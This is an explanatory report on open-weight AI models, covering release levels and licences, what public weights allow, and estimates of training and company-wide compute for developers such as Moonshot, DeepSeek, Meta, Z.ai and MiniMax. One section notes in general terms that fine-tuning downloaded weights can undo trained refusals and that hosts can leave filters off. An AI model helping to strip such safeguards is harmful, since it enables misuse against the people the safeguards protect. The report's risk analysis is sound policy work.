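# Compute growth at developers of open-weight AI models and the effects of open release

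## What it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Someone with suitable hardware can then run the model and change how it behaves without going through its developer. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, Meta in the United States and Mistral in France publish models this way. The developer of a closed model does not release the parameters, so outsiders use the model by sending requests to a service that the developer or a licensed host runs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models closed.

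### Parameters, tokens and chips

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with incoming text. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit of a neural network affects the next, and people in the field use "parameters" and "weights" almost interchangeably. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation.

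Training sets a model's parameters, which begin as random values. The model predicts the next token in a passage of real text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this across trillions of tokens. They then train the model further on example answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check, so that it follows instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

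Inference means running the finished model, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Generating each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter used. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 80 billion operations for each one, and a long answer contains thousands of tokens. Training needs more arithmetic per token because the algorithm must also calculate how to adjust each parameter. Both require specialised chips that perform thousands of these operations at once and keep the parameters in fast memory nearby.

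A developer pays for training before anyone uses the model, while the cost of inference grows with use. Publishing the weights spares other people the training cost, but they still need chips for inference.

Many of the largest open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts to reduce the arithmetic needed for each token. Much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called active parameters. For example, a model might have 10 billion parameters that every token uses, plus 64 experts of 1 billion parameters each, with a router that selects two experts per token. This model would have 74 billion parameters in total and 12 billion active ones. Running it requires enough memory for all 74 billion, since the next token may go to any expert,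 but each token requires arithmetic on only 12 billion, about a sixth of what a conventional model of the same size would require.

Real models use an even smaller share of their parameters for each token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running Moonshot's Kimi K3 model efficiently, describes a router that scores 896 experts for each token, keeps the top 16 and blends their outputs according to the scores, while two shared experts process every token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones. Meta ran the model on two high-end Apple desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory that the chip can read at 1.2 terabytes per second. If each parameter takes one byte, reading all 816 billion at that speed would take about 0.7 seconds per token. Reading only the 42 billion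 active parameters takes about 0.035 seconds, which is fast enough for practical work.

### From closed service to fully open

"Open" and "closed" are the two ends of a range. Irene Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files, divided the range into six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The table follows that division and places each system by how it was first released.

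| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Successive versions over a period of months | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Programming interface (API) | Access from the user's own software, sometimes with limited customisation | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
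| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

Staged release is a matter of timing, since GPT-2 eventually became available to download like any other open-weight model. A developer gives up the most control over a model when it goes from offering an API to offering a download. Until then, it holds the only copy and can change the terms of access at any time.

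Some developers have tried to keep control of released weights by approving each person who may download them. Solaiman judged this unreliable because researchers share files with one another. Meta's first LLaMA model is the standard example. Meta offered it to approved researchers in February 2023, and by March the weights were circulating publicly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the episode as evidence that nobody can enforce such limits in practice.

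Developers can also set terms of use through licences. DeepSeek publishes under the MIT licence, and Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the notice. Other developers attach conditions, which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, sorts into revenue thresholds, branding rules and restrictions on use. Kimi K3 has a revenue threshold, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). A company that runs a model-hosting business, and whose group revenue passes $20 million over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Muse Spark Open has a similar threshold. Lambert adds that the branding rules have mostly not taken hold and that courts have tested few of these terms. A large hosting company with lawyers will probably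 comply anyway, but an anonymous user with bad intentions has little reason to.

The distinction between "open-weight" and "open-source" comes from software. Open-source software includes its source code, the readable text that a programmer would edit. A file of weights has no equivalent text. Someone who has the file can change the weights through further training, but cannot tell from them what data produced the model or how the developer filtered that data. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, found that nobody had a clear answer to what the editable form of an AI system is. It developed an answer with outside contributors in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*.

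Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must describe it. A release can fall short because it lacks the data information or because its licence limits who may use the model, and many fall short on both counts.

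Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the data recipe that OSI asks for. Some models are fully open, including the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2, EleutherAI's Pythia and a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers. Nvidia's Nemotron models are partly open, with much but not all of their training data public. Researchers and standards bodies still argue over how much disclosure the word "open" should require. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Stanford computer scientist James Landay gave a practical reason to care about disclosure: an organisation that adopts a model of unknown origins may not know what is in it.

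### What changes once the weights are public

The most immediate change is that other people can run the model on their own machines. A hospital or bank can use it without sending confidential records to the developer. The largest models, though, need hardware that few individuals own. The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot AI recommends linked systems of 64 or more AI chips in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Individuals can instead rent access from a hosting company. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers already selling Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access.

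People can also modify the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A company might fine-tune a model on its own documents, and a research group might fine-tune one on a language that the developer neglected. Users can also shrink a model by storing its parameters at lower precision or by deleting some of them. Developers of closed models sometimes sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which methods to allow and what to charge.

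Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model typically trains it to refuse certain requests, runs separate filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts for abuse. Only the trained refusals are contained in the weights. Whoever runs a downloaded copy can leave the filters off, and further training can undo the refusals. Kapoor and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a closed model through its developer's service can weaken refusals too, so open and closed models differ in degree on this point.

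Researchers who have a model's weights can examine the calculations inside it and see how they produce an answer, which a chat window does not allow. They can also repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model, whereas closed developers regularly retire theirs. But researchers also need the training data to find out whether a bias came from it, or whether a model scored well on a test because the data contained the test questions.

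By default, a developer that releases a model's weights cannot see how people use the model. A closed developer can read requests, subject to its privacy terms, and suspend accounts. An open-weight developer might arrange some monitoring with hosting companies, which know which models they serve, but this would not cover copies on private computers.

A developer cannot take back a model after releasing its weights. It can delete the official download page, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. This protects businesses that build on downloaded weights, because the supplier cannot withdraw them. It also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous ability or a flaw after release cannot correct the copies already in circulation. Safety testing therefore has to happen before release, and it has to cover what others could turn the model into as well as the model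 itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests in which evaluators deliberately fine-tune a model for harmful tasks as uncommon in practice. How much danger a release adds depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

### From Llama to Kimi K3

Organisations published the weights of large language models before 2023, including BLOOM and OPT-175B in 2022, but Meta's Llama series made the practice popular. After the weights of the first LLaMA leaked beyond its approved users, Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone to download, on terms that allowed most commercial use. Mistral released Mistral 7B that September and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in December. Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, in July 2024.

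Attention then turned to Chinese developers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Alibaba released its Qwen3 family that April, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 followed in July. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026 and posted its weights on 27 July.

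The main Chinese developers of open-weight models are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax. In the United States, Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and the start-up Thinking Machines also publish weights. Mistral remains the main European developer. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the company's newest large release in October.

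Many of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, but figures for Chinese companies do not represent open-weight developers as a group. Figures for a whole company can also mislead. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced system than Muse Spark, closed. OpenAI and Google also hold back their best models, so the chips these companies own are a poor measure of the computing power behind their open releases.

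So far, open releases have stayed fairly close to closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that several flagship open-weight models came out roughly two to six months after a closed model first reached the same score. Staying that close takes money and chips, and a developer that gives its weights away must find both while other companies sell access to its models. Can these developers keep up as the cost of compute rises? If they do, what are the effects of near-frontier models that outsiders can run and alter, and that their developers cannot recall?

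## Training compute of released models, estimated from their published designs

Developers seldom announce how much compute they used to train a model, but those that release weights often publish enough to estimate it, namely how many parameters the model uses for each token and how many tokens it processed in training. By these estimates, the leading open-weight models of 2025 took about a fifth to a quarter of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. The largest training run that clearly produced an open-weight model is still the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024.

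### Six operations per parameter per token

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. Training begins with the same calculation, called the forward pass, which produces a prediction. A backward pass then carries the error in that prediction back through the network, layer by layer. Each layer requires two calculations of about the same size as the forward one. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, which determines how to adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the process can continue to the layer before. The backward pass therefore costs about four FLOP per parameter, which brings the total to six:

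training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Moonshot AI's paper *Kimi K2* (2025) lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter for each token, that comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger model, V4-Pro, and a smaller one, V4-Flash. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

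Training compute, like inference compute, depends only on the active parameters, those the model uses for each token. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens. One is a dense model, which uses all of its 8.59 billion parameters for every token. The other is a mixture of experts with 32.14 billion parameters, of which 3.83 billion are active. By the formula, the dense model took 0.54 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the mixture of experts 0.24 × 10²⁴, less than half the compute for almost four times as many parameters. The extra parameters can still improve quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Mistral's Mixtral, with 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters active, matches the quality of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 while using only as much compute as a 13-billion-parameter model.

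The definition of an active parameter is somewhat debatable. The appendix to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a count of 3.31 billion under Nvidia's convention and 3.75 billion, or 13% more, when the count includes the table that converts incoming tokens into numbers. The difference matters less for large models, where the table is a smaller share of the parameters.

The compute estimate for A.X K2, a model from the Korean company SK Telecom, can be roughly checked against hardware. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 33 billion active parameters and about 8.2 trillion tokens of pre-training (the long first stage of training), so the formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SK Telecom planned the run around 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, or 3.1 billion chip-seconds. Each chip would have had to average 5.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a little under a quarter of the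 B200's rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic. That is believable because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for memory and for one another. However, the 70 days come from the plan, not a log of the run, and the check would not catch an error of, say, 30%.

### Kimi K3 and the missing token count

The training compute of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model by total parameters, is harder to estimate because neither the paper's abstract nor Moonshot AI's model card gives the number of training tokens. Moonshot AI reports 104.2 billion active parameters, up from 32.6 billion in K2, and a from-scratch rebuild of the published design gives 104.1 billion. Each 10 trillion training tokens would have required about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed token count.

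| Assumed training tokens | Reason for considering it | Kimi K3's training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | Round number for scaling | 6.3 |
| 15.5 trillion | Same as Kimi K2 | 9.7 |
| 33 trillion | Same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21 |
| 50 trillion | Same ratio of tokens to active parameters as Kimi K2 | 32 |
| 61 trillion | Needed to match Llama 3.1 405B | 38 |

The middle of this range seems most likely. Moonshot AI had used 15.5 trillion tokens a year earlier and had little reason to use fewer on a larger model, while 50 trillion would be far more than other open-weight developers have reported. If K3 was trained on between 15.5 and 33 trillion tokens, its training compute was between that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and that of GPT-4.

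Moonshot AI also claims that K3 uses compute about 2.5 times more efficiently than K2 did. This efficiency refers to the quality of the model produced with a given amount of compute, so it does not change the count of training operations.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, keeps a database of models and estimates their training compute where it can. It labels its records Confident, Likely or Speculative. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for leading models since GPT-4.

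| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 21 | Likely |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 33 | Likely |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 | Confident |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 500 | Speculative |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | July 2025 | Open | 4.8 | Likely |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 | Confident |
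| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 66 | Speculative |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | 15 | Speculative |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | Open | 4.4 | Likely |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Open | 4.2 | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 | Likely |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 | Likely |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 | Likely |

The open-weight models of 2025 fall within a narrow range of estimated training compute, from 4.0 to 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Estimates for the closed models vary by a factor of more than thirty, and the two highest are Speculative. OpenAI and xAI have published neither parameter counts nor token counts for GPT-5 and Grok 4, so nobody outside can apply the formula to them. I would rely much more on the estimate that GPT-4 took four or five times as much compute as these open models than on any ratio involving Grok 4.

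OpenAI and Alibaba each have both open and closed models in the table, and each used more compute for its closed model. These comparisons within companies are useful because most of the open-weight rows are Chinese, so the table could otherwise be read as a comparison between China and the United States. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 within two days of each other in August 2025, and on Epoch AI's figures the closed model, GPT-5, took about 13 times as much compute. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max took about three times as much as the Qwen3 model that the company had opened two months before. The figures for both closed models are Speculative, but the pattern fits these companies' practice elsewhere of keeping their largest models for paying customers.

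Where a developer has published its design, Epoch AI's estimates agree well with the formula. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI took the finished K2 and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens. Across both stages, 30.5 trillion tokens at 192 billion FLOP each come to 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴. A model's total can therefore include compute from an earlier model's training. The additional training for K2.5 used about half the compute shown in the table.

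### Has any 2026 release passed Llama 3.1 405B?

Meta put the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38 in the units of the table. The model is dense, so all 405 billion parameters are active, and the formula implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Kimi K2 used almost exactly as many tokens, but Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 13 times as much compute because each token passes through more parameters.

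DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a quarter of Llama's training compute, even though it was trained on twice as many tokens. To match Llama's compute, the other large releases of 2026 would have needed far more tokens than open-weight developers have reported using. Nvidia lists 55 billion active parameters for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), so that model would have needed 115 trillion tokens. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion, would have needed about 150 trillion. V4-Pro's 33 trillion is among the highest published counts, and Epoch AI's figure for Qwen3-235B-A22B would correspond to about 36 trillion.

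Kimi K3 is the only real candidate to have broken Meta's record for training compute, because it needed relatively few tokens to do so, 61 trillion. Training on that many seems unlikely but possible, since the model's token count is undisclosed. If Kimi K3 did not break the record, Meta has held it for more than two years.

Active parameter counts also show no steady rise that would soon break the record. *K2-Horizon* (2026), released in November and unrelated to the Kimi models, has 375 billion parameters, of which only 23 billion are active. Its developers nonetheless rank it first or second among open-weight models on most of their coding and agentic benchmarks (tests in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps). With 23 billion active parameters, training on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

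### How fast is training compute growing?

Dividing a late model's compute by an early model's and converting the ratio into a yearly factor gives a growth rate, but the result varies greatly with the choice of models. The calculations below use June 2026, the date of its paper, for V4-Pro.

| From | To | Weights | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 0.5-fold |
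| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 2.3-fold |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 3.6-fold |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 1.6-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 4.7-fold |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | Closed | 3.9-fold |

The estimated growth rate of training compute for open-weight models depends on the starting model. Compute halves every year when measured from Llama 3.1 405B, but more than triples every year when measured from Kimi K2, released a year later. Between those releases, the lead in open models passed from Meta, which had trained a very large dense model, to developers of mixture-of-experts models with far fewer active parameters. The rate measured from Llama 3.1 405B therefore mostly reflects the change of design and developer.

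The later starting dates are better evidence of whether today's open-weight developers are increasing their training compute, and they suggest growth of between two- and fourfold a year. The period is short and the number of models small, so I would not extrapolate this rate far into the future. Moonshot AI's compute may have grown faster. It grew 3.2-fold in the year between K2 and K3 if both were trained on the same number of tokens, and nearly sevenfold if K3 was trained on as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

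For the closed models, the growth rate depends heavily on which model is the endpoint. GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out a month apart, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute. Growth since GPT-4 is 1.6-fold a year if GPT-5 is the endpoint and 3.9-fold if Grok 4 is. Growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 is 4.7-fold a year, but this figure covers less than six months and compares models from two companies.

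These ranges overlap too much to show whether open or closed training runs are growing faster. The data are also sparse for the newest models, where they would be most useful. Epoch AI's database includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, but has no compute figures for either. It also lists several open-weight models from that spring without compute figures, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1.

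### Smaller models, trained for longer

Training compute depends on the product of active parameters and training tokens, and open-weight developers have been increasing tokens much faster than parameters. An August 2025 analysis by Somala and Edelman, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight language models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had about 20 times as much data per parameter as the "Chinchilla" scaling laws recommend.

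Those laws come from a 2022 DeepMind study of how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. A developer can use that compute to train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The study found that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. Twenty times that ratio is about 400 tokens per parameter, which is close to Kimi K2's 484.

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
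|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 39 |
| A.X K2 | 260 | 12 |
| Kimi K2 | 480 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 670 | 21 |
| LLM-jp-4, dense | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2,500 | 110 |
| LLM-jp-4, mixture of experts | 2,700 | 330 |

Part of this rise is a side effect of the move to mixtures of experts. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B were trained on about the same amount of text, and K2's ratio is 12 times higher only because so few of its parameters are active. K2 and V4-Pro are close to DeepMind's old rule if the ratio is calculated with total parameters. DeepMind derived that rule from dense models, and it is not obvious which count to use for a mixture of experts. The smaller models in the table have high ratios on either count, so their developers really are training for much longer than the rule suggests.

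The Chinchilla rule accounts only for training compute. A developer that expects heavy use also cares about inference, which takes two FLOP per active parameter for every token. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters reaches a certain quality after 2 trillion training tokens, and a model with 50 billion needs 5 trillion to match it. The larger model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the smaller 1.5 × 10²⁴, but the smaller uses 100 billion fewer FLOP for every token it processes after release. Once it has processed 3 trillion tokens, these savings equal the extra training compute.

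With open weights, much of that saving goes to hosting companies and individual users, who are more likely to adopt a model they can afford to run. The developer benefits too, because later stages of training require the model to generate a lot of text. SK Telecom says it designed A.X K2 for fast inference rather than the most efficient use of training compute. The model's ratio is still fairly low because SK Telecom's chips could not process all the text it had, so it filtered about 16.2 trillion candidate tokens down to roughly 8 trillion.

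### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is probably reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The formula covers tokens that a model reads, but in reinforcement learning the model must first generate them. Generating a token takes two FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. For V4-Pro, generating and training on a trillion tokens would add 0.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 4% of the pre-training estimate. Attempts that the developer discards also take compute to generate.

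Even an addition of that size can matter for V4-Pro, because its estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is just below 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The number of tokens developers generate at this stage is mostly unknown, but their methods suggest it is substantial. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of several areas, such as mathematics and coding. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists had learned. Moonshot AI did something similar for K3. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which a model can practise tasks, across training and evaluation. Converting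 that count into FLOP would require knowing how much text the models produced in each sandbox. Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2, is 40% above the pre-training estimate for K2. The difference presumably includes an allowance for later training, though its size is largely a judgement.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, is probably a smaller item. A model with 32 billion active parameters can write a trillion tokens for about 0.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2% of the compute used to train Kimi K2. It needs more compute per token kept if the developer discards most of the drafts. SK Telecom wrote some of A.X K2's training data with its own models and some with stronger open-weight models from other developers. A.X K2's total doesn't include the compute used to train those stronger models.

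The formula counts only the successful training run, so it leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments. Epoch AI compared final training runs with total research and development compute at a few companies and found that the final runs used only part of the total.

Long inputs cause a different error, because a model also does arithmetic to relate each token to the ones before it. This step, called attention, takes compute that grows with the length of the input rather than with the number of parameters. DeepSeek reports that, with a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs only 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor V3.2, even though it has 49 billion active parameters and V3.2 has 37 billion. Parameter counts alone would predict an increase of about a third. The error is small when developers train mostly on short passages and grows as they add long ones.

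FLOP counts also don't distinguish between operations on 16-bit and 4-bit numbers, but recent Nvidia chips roughly double their top speed each time the number of bits halves. Two training runs with the same FLOP count can therefore need quite different numbers of chips, so inferring a developer's hardware from its models requires knowing the number format. Nvidia pre-trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in a 4-bit format. DeepSeek distributes the V4 base models mostly in 8-bit form and stores the experts of the finished versions in 4-bit form. Using fewer bits does not always bring the full speedup, however. DeepSeek notes that current hardware multiplies 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than two 8-bit ones.

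Finally, models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in performance. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has as many active parameters as its predecessor and was trained on about 15% fewer tokens, yet it scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model that DeepSeek released after V4. The paper lists two figures for active parameters, 8 billion and 16 billion, both far below V4-Pro's 49 billion. In DeepSeek's own tests, the new base model performed about as well as V4-Pro's, which the company attributes partly to better selection of training data.

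## Company-wide compute, estimated from filings, chip counts and cloud rental

Besides training the models they release, developers use compute to run experiments, generate training data, train models they never publish and serve customers. Few companies disclose the total. The firmest evidence comes from the listing documents of two Chinese open-weight developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed part of their compute when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For other developers, analysts estimate the number of chips from sales records, smuggling cases and news of data-centre deals. By these estimates, leading Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the compute of leading American ones, though the error ranges are wide.

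### What MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed

The two companies' listing documents include their spending on R&D compute, which is all the compute a company uses to develop models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of that money went to final training runs, which produced the released models. They compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

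| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

OpenAI spent 23 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. The real gap was probably larger, because the figures for the two Chinese companies come from later periods and spending across the industry was rising. Denain and Wu had to use those periods because neither company had published accounts for the whole of 2025. They matched each period with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development some months before its release.

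The R&D totals come from company accounts, but the shares are estimates. To price a final run, Denain and Wu converted its training compute into hours of chip time and multiplied by a rental price:

cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI puts the training compute of Z.ai's GLM-4.6 at 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cost estimates here assume 15% to 35% utilisation (the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves) for the main part of training, on Nvidia H800 chips that cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the run would take 4.9 million chip-hours and cost about $10 million. The estimate rises to $25 million under the least favourable assumptions and falls to $5 million under the most favourable.

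Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing new values from these ranges each time. Within each repetition they used the same utilisation and price for every model, because they reasoned that market conditions affect all of a company's runs alike. Errors in those two assumptions therefore do not cancel out across models.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because it depends on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose training compute the company has not published. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02 cost $18 million to train, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. The median estimate accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share for final runs drops from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes the cost of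 Hailuo experiments.

Z.ai's total covers fees to outside computing suppliers but not the cost of equipment that Z.ai owns or leases, so its real R&D compute was higher. MiniMax's total is more complete because the company rents all its compute from cloud providers.

The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Even so, all three companies spent most of their R&D compute budgets on something other than final runs, though they differ greatly in size. Z.ai spent about seven dollars on other development work for every dollar on final runs. A released model's training compute is therefore a poor guide to how much compute its developer needed to make it.

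### How fast the two companies' spending is growing

Later accounts give total R&D spending, including salaries, without separating out compute. The investor news service Webull lists Z.ai's total as 84 million yuan in 2022 and 529 million in 2023. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under Z.ai's legal name, lists 2.20 billion yuan for 2024 and 3.18 billion for 2025. Spending grew sixfold in 2023, fourfold in 2024 and 45% in 2025.

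Even the 45% may overstate the growth in compute. Z.ai's share-based pay rose from 24 million to 558 million yuan across the company, and some of that went to researchers. Excluding the researchers' portion, R&D spending grew by between 20% and 45%. Z.ai also switched from mainly leasing equipment in 2024, which it recorded as capital expenditure, to mostly buying computing as a service in 2025. Its capital expenditure fell by 84% as a result, and part of the rise in R&D spending may be costs that it would previously have recorded as capital expenditure.

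MiniMax is growing faster. Bu (2026), in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源*, reported that the company spent $297 million on R&D in the first half of 2026, 2.4 times as much as a year earlier and 2.5 times its revenue. The founder, Yan Junjie, told investors in August that text models get about four times the training resources of video models, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). Video would therefore get about a fifth of the resources used for text and video together. Either MiniMax has shifted towards text since 2025 or Denain and Wu's estimate for Hailuo was somewhat high.

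### Chip counts for the largest developers

Most developers publish no comparable accounts, so analysts estimate how many chips each one can use. In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026), Pilz and Khan of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, measure this access in B300-equivalents. One B300-equivalent is the computing capacity of one B300, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip. They project an average of 1.37 million B300-equivalents for the top five American developers and 130,000 for the top five Chinese ones. They estimate the ratio at 10 to 1, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18. They project about 35,000 for DeepSeek.

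IFP's report argues for tighter export controls, and that argument is stronger if the American lead is large but threatened. However, the interval is wide enough to allow for considerable error, and other groups' estimates also show an American lead.

The ratio compares countries and would be misleading as a comparison between open and closed developers. ByteDance has the most compute of any Chinese developer but mostly keeps its best models closed, so the Chinese average overstates what a typical open-weight developer has. DeepSeek's 35,000 is probably a better guide for the start-ups. Some of the American companies with the most chips also publish weights.

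How much could DeepSeek do with 35,000 B300-equivalents? Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the B300's peak speed as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose DeepSeek put every chip on one training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than V4-Pro took, and achieved 30% utilisation:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

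10²⁵ ÷ (2.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 380,000 seconds, or 4.4 days

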